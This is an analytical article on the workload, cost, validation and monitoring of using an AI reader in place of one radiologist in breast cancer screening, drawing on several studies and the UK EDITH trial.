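Replacing one of two radiologists with AI removes half of the human readings. Dembrower and colleagues compare this 50% with the 44% saved through triage in MASAI and call both large workload reductions. But reading is only part of the work, and the AI sends more cases to arbitration, which takes longer than a reading and usually involves more than one person. Women whose images the software cannot process still need two human readers.

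### A formula for the work per woman

The simplest unit of work is one reading by one person. Four quantities then determine the work per woman screened:

- *a*₀ is the share of women whose cases go to arbitration after two human readings.
- *a*₁ is the share whose cases go to arbitration when the AI replaces one reader.
- *k* is the staff time that one arbitration takes, counted in single readings. If two people spend two minutes on a case and a reading takes one minute, *k* is 4.
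- *e* is the share of women whom the AI cannot process, who still need a second human reading.

Two human readers: 2 + *k* × *a*₀

One reader and AI: 1 + *e* + *k* × *a*₁

Sharma and colleagues' *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the change on 275,900 examinations, and arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The study left out examinations that the AI could not process, so *e* is 0. If an arbitration takes as long as a reading (*k* = 1), the work falls from 2.033 to 1.123 readings per woman, a saving of 44.8%. If it takes four times as long (*k* = 4), the work falls from 2.132 to 1.492, a saving of 30.0%. The article gives these two savings as the ends of its range.

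Subtracting the second line of the formula from the first gives the number of readings saved per woman:

1 − *e* − *k* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀)

The saving disappears when *k* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) reaches 1 − *e*. With Sharma and colleagues' figures, that happens when *k* is 1 / 0.09, or about 11. If a panel of three each spent four times as long on a case as on a reading, *k* would be 12, and the programme would do more work with the AI than without it.

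The break-even point depends heavily on how often the AI disagrees with the remaining reader. At *k* = 4, the Hungarian sites in the study would have saved 38.2% of the work and Leeds 24.0%. The AI correctly cleared 96.1% of healthy women in Hungary and 89.2% in Leeds, so it sent far more of them to arbitration in Leeds.

Leaving out women whose mammograms the AI cannot process slightly overstates the saving. Their mammograms take as much work as before, so the saving applies only to everyone else. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the AI excluded 8.7% of women. At that rate, the 30.0% saving reported by Sharma and colleagues would fall to about 27%. In Aberdeen, the AI did not read 10.4% of examinations.

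### Three studies at five readings per arbitration

Kelly and colleagues included women whose mammograms the AI could not process. In their simulation, human readings fell from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitrations rose from 7,740 to 12,408. They assumed that an arbitration takes as much time as five readings, so the total workload fell from 288,616 to 195,983 reading equivalents, a saving of 32.1%. The extra arbitrations took up about a fifth of the time saved on readings.

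Warren and colleagues used the same value of *k* at their two centres but found very different increases in arbitration. At the first, which arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the second, which arbitrates every flag, they rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Warren and colleagues report that reading time fell by 36% and 44%.

Those two savings are too high. At *k* = 5, the counts in the same table give 33% at the first centre and 34% at the second. The article does not explain the difference, but dividing the net saving by the time spent on the original readings alone, without the human arm's arbitration time, reproduces its figures exactly. Arbitration made up 22% of the original work at the second centre, so leaving it out makes a large difference there. The article also says its figures account for the excluded women, but the calculation that reproduces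 them does not. With those women included, the overall saving for both centres would be about 31%.

The second centre saved the equivalent of 0.87 readings per woman, compared with 0.72 at the first. The corrected percentages are almost the same only because the second centre had more work to begin with. The absolute saving is therefore the better figure for a manager who wants to know how many hours will become available.

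In ScreenTrustCAD, arbitration rose much less. For every 100,000 women, 7,384 cases went to a consensus meeting when two radiologists read the mammograms, and 8,946 when one radiologist and AI did. Replacing one radiologist with AI would avoid 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. If a discussion takes as much time as five readings (*k* = 5), the saving is 39%. The saving would disappear if a discussion took as much time as 64 readings.

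The Stockholm hospital had an advantage because it already discussed every case that either of two blinded radiologists flagged, so many of the cases the AI flagged would have been discussed anyway. At Sharma and colleagues' sites, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which probably kept the original number of disagreements low.

### How long an arbitration takes

All these savings depend on a value of *k* that the researchers assumed. Kelly and colleagues based theirs on a 2005 British study from the film era, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a reading took 25.

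Norwegian programmes have better data on reading times. In *A randomized controlled trial of digital breast tomosynthesis versus digital mammography* (2018), Aase, Holen and colleagues used software to time radiologists in Bergen from when they entered a woman's ID until they recorded the result. An ordinary mammogram took an average of 41 seconds to read, and a consensus discussion took 2 minutes and 12 seconds. Hovda and colleagues also found an average of 41 seconds in 438,484 readings from 2024.

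By coincidence, the Norwegian consensus time is also 132 seconds, but this is the time per case, regardless of how many radiologists take part. With two radiologists, *k* is 6.4, and with three it is 9.7. Hovda and colleagues assume an average of 2.5, which gives a *k* of about 8. The median reading takes 25 seconds in both the Norwegian and British data, but a programme's total reading time depends on the mean, which a minority of slow cases raises.

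For planning, Hovda and colleagues rounded the times up to one minute for a reading and five minutes for a consensus discussion, to allow for work outside the recorded intervals. They rounded the discussion up by more than the reading, so their figures give a *k* of 12.5. That is probably too high for most programmes but useful as an upper value to test.

The table applies the assumed, measured and planning values to the studies. It also includes Lehnen and colleagues' calculation for their German service. Only the row for Kelly and colleagues includes women whose mammograms the AI could not process.

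| Study | Arbitration, two readers | Arbitration, one reader and AI | Saving at *k* = 5 | Saving at *k* = 8 | Saving at *k* = 12.5 | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 3.3% | 12.3% | 25% | 12% | 5% more work | 11 |
| Warren and colleagues, first centre | 3.9% | 9.4% | 33% | 24% | 13% | 18 |
| Kelly and colleagues | 6.2% | 9.9% | 32% | 25% | 17% | 25 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 9.1% | 12.0% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 35 |
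| Warren and colleagues, second centre | 11.3% | 13.8% | 34% | 27% | 20% | 40 |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 7.4% | 8.9% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 64 |

A realistic saving therefore seems to be between a quarter and a third in most of these settings, but well below that at Sharma and colleagues' sites. At the measured Norwegian times and with 2.5 people per discussion, a programme that screens 10,000 women would save 114 hours of reading. Extra arbitrations would take up 83 of those hours at Sharma and colleagues' arbitration rates, leaving 31, and 14 at Stockholm's rates, leaving 100.

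Sossavi and colleagues list the changes in arbitration for several other studies, though their table contains at least one error. In the Western Australian study by Marinovich and colleagues, arbitration rose by 15 percentage points at one operating point, which would give a break-even *k* of about 7, and by about 5 points at a stricter one, which would give about 20. A programme with Norway's arbitration times would save nothing at the first operating point. In a Danish study by Elhakim and colleagues, arbitration rose by 2.2 points at one cut-off and 1.1 at another, giving a break-even *k* of about 45 and 90 respectively. Arbitrations doubled in the German study by Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues. In a study by Seker and colleagues, they rose by 32% while readings fell by only 23%. Dahlblom and colleagues chose a threshold that left the number of arbitrations about the same.

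Programmes that use tomosynthesis can save more time, because each reading that the AI replaces takes longer and *k* is lower. In Bergen, a tomosynthesis examination took 71 seconds to read and 3 minutes and 12 seconds to discuss, which gives a *k* of 5.4 with two radiologists and 8.1 with three.

### Cases flagged only by AI may be quicker to settle

The formula uses one value of *k* for every arbitration, but most of the extra cases are flagged only by the AI, and these may take less time than a disagreement between two people. De Vries and colleagues timed 1,335 such reviews in Aberdeen. About 63% took no more than 30 seconds, and another 27% no more than a minute. If every review had taken the longest time in its band, the average would have been 49 seconds. They put an ordinary reading at 59 seconds, so *k* for these cases would be at most 1.7 with two reviewers and 2.5 with three.

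This is good evidence that the table understates the savings, though arbitrators might take longer over a mammogram that only one person, rather than two, has read. A programme can settle this by timing its own arbitrations for a few weeks and recording who raised each flag and how many people took part.

The number of people who review each case affects the work saved, even when reviews are quick. In Aberdeen's main proposed workflow, one human reader and the AI can clear a mammogram, and a second person reads it if either flags it. Arbitrators also review cases that the AI flags but the service would not otherwise recall. De Vries and colleagues calculated that this workflow would reduce human readings by 31% if one person did each extra review, 25% if two did and 19% if three did. The AI flagged 12.4% of women for extra review, so each additional reviewer reduces the saving by about six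 percentage points.

### Sending AI flags to an ordinary reader first

A programme can avoid much of the extra arbitration by having a second person read the mammogram whenever the AI and the first reader disagree, and sending it to arbitration only if the two people disagree. The formula counts an ordinary reading as 1 and an arbitration as *k*. With Sharma and colleagues' rates, 12.3% of women would need the second human reading and at most 3.3% would go to arbitration. At *k* = 4, the saving would be at least 41% instead of 30%, and at *k* = 12.5 it would still be about 36%.

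When Sharma and colleagues simulated cancer detection, they in effect followed this less laborious rule, because they let the original second reader settle new disagreements. But they estimated the workload as if every one of these cases went to arbitration. The accuracy and workload results therefore describe two slightly different programmes.

The drawback is that if the second person also misses a cancer that only the AI flagged, no arbitrator sees the AI's mark and the cancer goes undetected. In Aberdeen, a similar rule that used the AI only to confirm normal readings would have saved 37% of the work and detected every cancer that routine reading had found, but no others. The service's main workflow saves less work because it includes a review of the AI's other flags, which found 11 more cancers.

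### Who does the extra work

A programme may save hours overall and still run short of arbitrators. Kelly and colleagues note that some British services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. If radiographers did all the readings at Warren and colleagues' first centre and radiologists did all the arbitration, the AI would increase the radiologists' arbitration work by 142% without saving them any reading time.

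The difference is larger in pay than in time. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) uses average annual salaries of £113,962 for radiologists and £45,600 for radiographers. A minute of a radiologist's time therefore costs 2.5 times as much as a minute of a radiographer's, and an arbitration by a radiologist that takes as long as five readings costs as much as 12.5 readings by a radiographer. At the first London centre, the saving would then be 13% of pay, compared with 33% of time.

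Arbitration is also harder to schedule than reading. One person can read mammograms alone whenever they have time, and Hill and Roadevin mention services that send readings to other sites or outside companies. A consensus meeting needs two or more people to be free at once. Before introducing an AI reader, a service should work out how many more arbitration sessions it will need and who will attend them. If those people are already the bottleneck, the service can choose a stricter operating point for the AI or send its flags to an ordinary reader first.

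Even halving the readings would free only a small part of a radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading takes 6.5 person-years a year across Norway. The AI would save 3.3 of them, or about six working days a year for each of the 95 radiologists. This is 21% of the time they spend on reading, consensus and recalls, and 4.5% of all their work. Reading takes from 5% to 21% of radiologists' time, depending on the centre, so some would hardly notice the change.

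These estimates are based on one minute per reading and no change in consensus work. At the measured average of 41 seconds per reading, the AI would save only about 2.2 person-years. If the share of cases discussed rose from 7.2% to 10%, consensus would take another 1.1 person-years, about a third of the planned saving.

### Recalls can cancel the saving

In Norway, a recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, as much as 60 readings at a minute each. Replacing one reader with AI saves one reading per woman, so one extra recall for every 60 women would use up all the time saved. The recall rate would then be 1.7 percentage points higher, for example 4.9% instead of 3.2%. At the measured reading time, a rise of 1.1 points would use it up. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of work, more than the 3.3 that the AI saves.

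A fall in recalls can offset the work added by extra consensus discussions. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI led to 131 fewer recalls per 100,000 women than two radiologists. If a recall takes an hour and a reading takes a minute, those recalls would take as much time as 7,860 readings. The 1,562 extra consensus discussions would take as much time as 7,810 readings if each took as long as five readings (*k* = 5), so the two changes nearly cancel out. Other programmes might not see the same fall in recalls, and the work saved depends heavily on it. A programme that tracks only reading time could report a large saving while its clinics become busier.

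### What the software costs

Hill and Roadevin put the cost of the AI at £5.91 per screening (a £2.02 licence fee plus £3.89 for computing, governance and staff oversight), compared with £25.11 for one human reading. In their model of the British programme, replacing one reader with the AI saves £31.07 per woman invited over her lifetime and adds 0.00019 quality-adjusted life-years, or less than two hours in full health. The model assumes that one extra reader settles each disagreement, so it leaves out most of the cost that an arbitration panel would add.

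The £25.11 is hard to reconcile with measured reading times. A radiologist who earns £113,962 a year and works 1,260 hours, the number Hovda and colleagues use, earns about £1.50 a minute, so £25.11 would pay for nearly 17 minutes. Employer contributions, locum fees and arbitration would raise the cost of a reading, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Guerriero and colleagues' older analysis of computer-aided detection valued the reading time saved at about £1.18 per woman. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* tests an outside company's fee of €4.80 per examination.

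On any of these lower figures, the AI costs more than the human reading it replaces. The Swedish model shows how sensitive the result is. With the hospital's own staff, having one person and the AI read every mammogram saved €8,439 in screening costs. The model's main AI strategy keeps two human readers for higher-risk mammograms. With reading outsourced at €4.80, this strategy added €31,752 to screening costs. It still saved €28,120 once cancer care costs were included, so its financial case depended on finding cancers earlier.

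A programme that has money but cannot recruit radiologists may sensibly pay more for an AI reading than for a human one. AI reading is harder to justify as a way of cutting costs, especially at a small centre. The smallest Norwegian centre has one radiologist position and screened 5,635 women in 2024. Reading takes 27 working days a year there, and an AI reader would free 13 or 14 of them. Hovda and colleagues warn that local validation, pilot testing and quality checks also need radiologists, and at a centre of that size this work could easily take up all the days saved.

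## Putting an AI reader into service and checking it

A programme has to test an AI reader on the programme's own mammograms before relying on it, because X-ray machines, the women screened and human readers differ between programmes. The programme also has to keep checking the software afterwards.

### Testing on local past cases

The programme first runs the AI on past mammograms with known outcomes and compares its flags with the original readers' decisions. It needs separate groups of women for choosing the operating point and for the test. For the London study by Warren and colleagues, Google chose the operating point using 10,000 cases from each centre, and the researchers then excluded those women from the test.

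A bad result at this stage is a reason to stop. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* describes an evaluation by radiologists in Derby in which the software recalled more women than the human readers did and missed significantly more cancers.

Incomplete records can make the results of a local test look better than they should. Both London centres had fewer interval cancers in their own databases than in the national system, so the researchers had to add the missing ones. A centre that relied on its own database would count some missed cancers as correct all-clears.

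The number of cancers is also small. Ten thousand British mammograms include about 80 screen-detected cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about seven percentage points. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity in a single group of women, such as one ethnic group, to within five points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their own detection rate it would take 19,000 to 25,000. Most centres would need to pool their data with others.

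The test should also cover every type of X-ray machine the programme uses. Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the NHS programme, but only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system came from Siemens machines. Among 35 women with cancer whose images came from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with one reader and AI than with two readers. This difference of two women could easily be chance, but it is a good reason to test Siemens images separately. GE makes 31% of NHS machines, but only 271 of the 45,602 women in the study had GE images, too few to show how well the AI works on them.

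The past cases also show how many women's mammograms the AI cannot read. Warren and colleagues excluded 8.7% of women because they had implants, had more or fewer than four images, or needed their images retaken. Larger breasts can need more than four images, as a radiologist points out in a consultation response published with the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021). The centre should check what its software does when the AI returns no result. If the worklist treats a missing result as a normal one, these women will get only one reading without anyone noticing.

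### Fitting the operating point to arbitration capacity

The operating point also has to be set so that arbitrators have time for all their cases. Kelly and colleagues allowed the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did, and required the predicted arbitration rate to stay below 2.5 times the rate with two human readers.

The second limit suits some centres better than others. At the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements, 3.9% of women went to arbitration with two human readers, so the limit would be just under 10%. At the centre that arbitrates every flag, the rate was 11.3%, so the limit would be 28%. Basing the limit on arbitrators' available hours is safer. If a centre screens 200 women a week and its arbitrators can review 20 cases, the operating point has to keep arbitration below 10%, with some room for busy weeks.

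An operating point that suits one mammography machine may not suit its replacement. Google's system flagged 6.3% of women examined on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those examined on a newer one. A centre that replaced all its older machines with the newer model could expect about 460 more flags per 10,000 women, even if the women and the software stayed the same.

### Running the AI silently

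In a silent run, the AI reads new mammograms but nobody acts on its verdicts. The London run lasted about two months and covered 9,266 women at 12 sites. The AI flagged far more women than intended because the researchers had set its operating point using images from about 2016. If the first service had acted on its verdicts, arbitrators there could have received up to 55 more cases per 1,000 women than the first limit allowed.

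The AI could still tell cancers from normal mammograms as well as before. Its area under the curve was 0.98, the same as on the older images when the researchers counted only screen-detected cancers. But its scores had shifted, so the old cut-off now produced too many false alarms. Kelly and colleagues blame newer machines, changes in the women attending, and human readers who had become stricter since 2016. They expect that a new cut-off can correct a moderate shift, but that a large change in the images may require retraining.

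The correction lowered the AI's flag rate at the first service to two percentage points above the first reader's, just within the limit. At the second service, the AI's rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's (10% versus 4.7%). A programme should repeat the silent run after each adjustment until the AI stays within its limits.

Silent running also reveals practical problems. The national screening software could not record the AI's result automatically. The software also required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not give. Eight of the nine services that the researchers interviewed still used paper to track which reading came next. Speed was not a problem, as the AI typically returned its result within 18 minutes, about two days before the first human reading.

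A silent run cannot show how arbitrators will respond to the AI's flags, because they never see them.

### Going live

The safest way to start is to keep both human readers for a while and let the AI add flags. Each centre in the UK's EDITH trial begins with a short period in which two experts read the mammograms as usual and may also consider the AI's result, so that staff can check the system and get used to it, according to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*. The centre can then measure how many extra cases go to arbitration before it gives up the second human reading.

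A screening programme also needs a plan for returning to two human readers for every mammogram if the software fails or the supplier withdraws it. That will be difficult if the second readers have moved to other work.

Testing should continue after the AI reader goes live. Warren and colleagues cite research in which an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI reader's performance. An upgrade can alter the images in ways that affect the AI even if radiologists see little difference. The programme should ask for notice of upgrades to both the X-ray machines and the AI, and run the AI silently again after a major upgrade.

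Tracking flag rates separately for each mammography machine makes such a change easier to spot. If the AI and the human readers both start flagging more women, the mix of women being screened has probably changed, perhaps because more are attending for the first time. If only the AI's rate changes, and only on one machine, the likely cause is that machine or its software.

### What a programme can see in weeks and what takes years

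The table shows what to expect at a centre that screens 10,000 women a year, or 200 in each of 50 working weeks. It assumes that the AI flags 6.5% of women, 9.4% go to arbitration and 4% are recalled. It also assumes eight screen-detected and three interval cancers per 1,000 women. The ranges show how far chance alone would usually move each number.

| Measure | In a week | In a year | When the centre knows |
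|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 13 (6–20) | 650 (600–700) | The same day |
| Arbitrations | 19 (11–27) | 940 (880–1,000) | Within days |
| Recalls | 8 (3–13) | 400 (360–440) | Within days |
| Screen-detected cancers | 1 or 2 (0–4) | 80 (62–98) | Within weeks, after further tests |
| Interval cancers | Not yet known | 30 (19–41) | Up to three years later |

Weekly figures quickly reveal large errors in the operating point. The centre would notice almost at once if the AI's flags doubled from 13 to 26 a week. Problems take much longer to see in cancer detection. Even over a full year, a 10% fall in cancers detected, from 80 to 72, would be within the normal range. The positive predictive value of recall also needs about a year of data, and even then chance would move it between about 16% and 24%.

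None of the fast measures can reveal a cancer that the reader and the AI both miss. The woman is not flagged, discussed or recalled, so her records look the same as a healthy woman's until she develops a symptom or returns for her next screening.

Fast measures can improve while the AI gets worse. Suppose an upgrade makes the AI less sensitive, so that each year it misses six cancers that only it would have caught before. It also no longer flags 24 healthy women whom the arbitrators would have recalled. Annual recalls fall from 400 to 370 and detected cancers from 80 to 74. The positive predictive value is still 20%, the arbitrators have less to do, and both totals are within their normal ranges, so the loss would show up only in the interval and next-round cancers.

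A programme can find some of the AI's misses within weeks, when the human reader flags a cancer that the AI passed and the woman is recalled. The centre should keep a list of these cases and look for patterns, such as one type of tumour or one machine. The list will not include cancers that both the AI and the human reader missed.

Another option is to give a random sample of women a second human reading. This helps check whether flag rates are drifting, but it finds few cancers. In ScreenTrustCAD, the second radiologist alone flagged only about one cancer per 7,000 women. A centre that re-read 5% of its 10,000 mammograms a year would find one such cancer about every 14 years. Sampling at the same rate across the roughly 2.1 million women screened in the UK each year would find about 15 a year, which is a good argument for national monitoring.

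A fixed set of old mammograms can show whether a new version of the AI behaves differently from the last one. The UK National Screening Committee supported a national test set but warned that each system can be tested on it only a limited number of times, because developers could tune the software to it. Old images also cannot show how well the AI will read images from a new X-ray machine.

### Routine use in Stockholm

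Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm has used an AI reader in place of one radiologist since June 2023. The results published so far show higher detection and fewer recalls than before the pandemic, both of which can be measured soon after screening. By the spring of 2026, two years had passed since screening for all the women in the first nine months of that comparison, so the hospital should now be able to count their interval cancers. That count would be more informative than another year of detection figures.

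### The EDITH trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is a randomised trial of AI in the UK's breast screening programme. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would test five AI systems from April 2025, but recruitment did not start until November 2026. Cambridge University Hospitals was the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

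The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women, which news reports round up to nearly 700,000. Each centre randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three arms:

- Two human experts read each mammogram without AI.
- One expert reads each mammogram and the AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI scores each mammogram first. One expert reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and the experts can see the AI's result. Cases with very high scores always go to arbitration.

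In all three arms, disagreements over recall go to human arbitrators. Women whose mammograms the AI can't read get two human readers but still count in the arm they were assigned to, so the results will reflect the whole programme.

Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random. Only about six centres use each of the five systems, so differences between centres could look like differences between systems. The researchers therefore plan to run the systems on the same stored mammograms towards the end of the trial.

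The main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. For each AI arm, the researchers want to show at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They based the detection target on MASAI, which tested triage. That target looks too ambitious for the arm in which AI replaces a reader, since this change detected only about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in both ScreenTrustCAD and the London arbitration study. The AI could miss the target even if it matched a second reader and saved a good deal of work.

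The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. Recruitment was registered to run from May 2026 to November 2028. If recruitment takes equally long from its later start, it will end in mid-2029, and the three-year count of interval cancers will not be complete until mid-2032. That count should be worth waiting for, because each arm would have about 660 interval cancers among about 220,000 women, whereas MASAI had only 175 in total. With 660 in each arm, chance would move the ratio between two arms by about 11% either way, or somewhat more because the trial randomises whole clinic days.

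### Official recommendations

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the UK's governments on screening, does not recommend AI readers for routine use. In a 2021 paper, it found the evidence very low in quality and said that AI could make the programme better or worse. No prospective study had compared screening with and without AI, it noted, and nobody knew how human readers would respond to AI. Trials have since provided some of the missing evidence, but the committee's *Breast cancer* page still gives the 2021 conclusion, with the next review due in 2025 to 2026. The committee helped to set up EDITH.

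The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* is less cautious and presents as fact that the technology lets one specialist safely do the work of two, which the trial is supposed to test. Zhang (2026) reports for the Xinhua news agency, in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, that the NHS will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective as current reading. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

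The European Commission's guideline group decided on new recommendations about AI in July 2023, according to its *Working groups* page. Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian Mammography Screening Group, said in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* that the European recommendations give AI a role alongside two independent radiologists. Italian scientific societies have since added a recommendation that goes further and is expected to free staff for other tasks, according to the article.

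### Responsibility, consent and practice

If a reader and the AI both miss a cancer, the reader may seem to be the only one who can be blamed, even though the programme removed the second reader. Arbitrators also worry about blame, because an AI flag they overruled stays on record and may look obvious if the woman is later found to have cancer. Readers are not responsible for a badly chosen operating point or an untested upgrade, even though a person still reads every mammogram and people settle every disagreement. The programme and the supplier should agree in writing who answers for each of these before the AI goes live. EDITH's sponsors have insurance and an independent complaints process, but these cover the trial, not routine use afterwards.

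Consent is more contentious because EDITH includes women unless they opt out. They receive a link to the information with their screening invitation, and many may never open it. They also don't learn which group they were in. If a woman has registered a general objection to the use of her health data for research, the trial will not collect her data, but AI may still read her mammograms unless she also tells the screening centre.

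The argument for opt-out consent is that volunteers might not represent the women who attend screening. In the Stockholm MRI trial, only 34% of those invited took part. An ethics committee approved EDITH, women who object in time get two human readers, and at least one human reads every mammogram in the AI arms. Few women may object. Only 43 opted out of the silent run in London, although the AI had no effect on their care.

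The opt-out is fair only if the information is clear, and EDITH's could be clearer. It describes the second arm as AI looking for cancers that the expert might have missed, while the registration says that AI replaces the second reader. The May version of the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) also said that at least two human experts would make the final decisions about cancer detection. The current version says only that at least one will look at the images, which is more accurate because a woman gets the all-clear after one human reading if neither the reader nor the AI finds anything.

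Readers may also lose skill if they read less. A reader at the English minimum of 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 44 screen-detected cancers. If AI halved the readings and the same staff shared the rest, that reader would read 2,500 mammograms, which is below the minimum, and see about 22 cancers. Triage could make this worse for anyone who read only low-scoring mammograms, which hardly ever show cancer.

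A programme can respond by having fewer people read more mammograms each, though this leaves fewer trained readers if the AI fails. It can also mix high- and low-scoring cases in each reader's list and provide regular practice on old cases with known outcomes. The trials so far were not designed to measure whether readers lose skill, but EDITH will record readers' experience, reading volume and performance. To detect a loss of skill, a programme would also have to test readers regularly without the AI.
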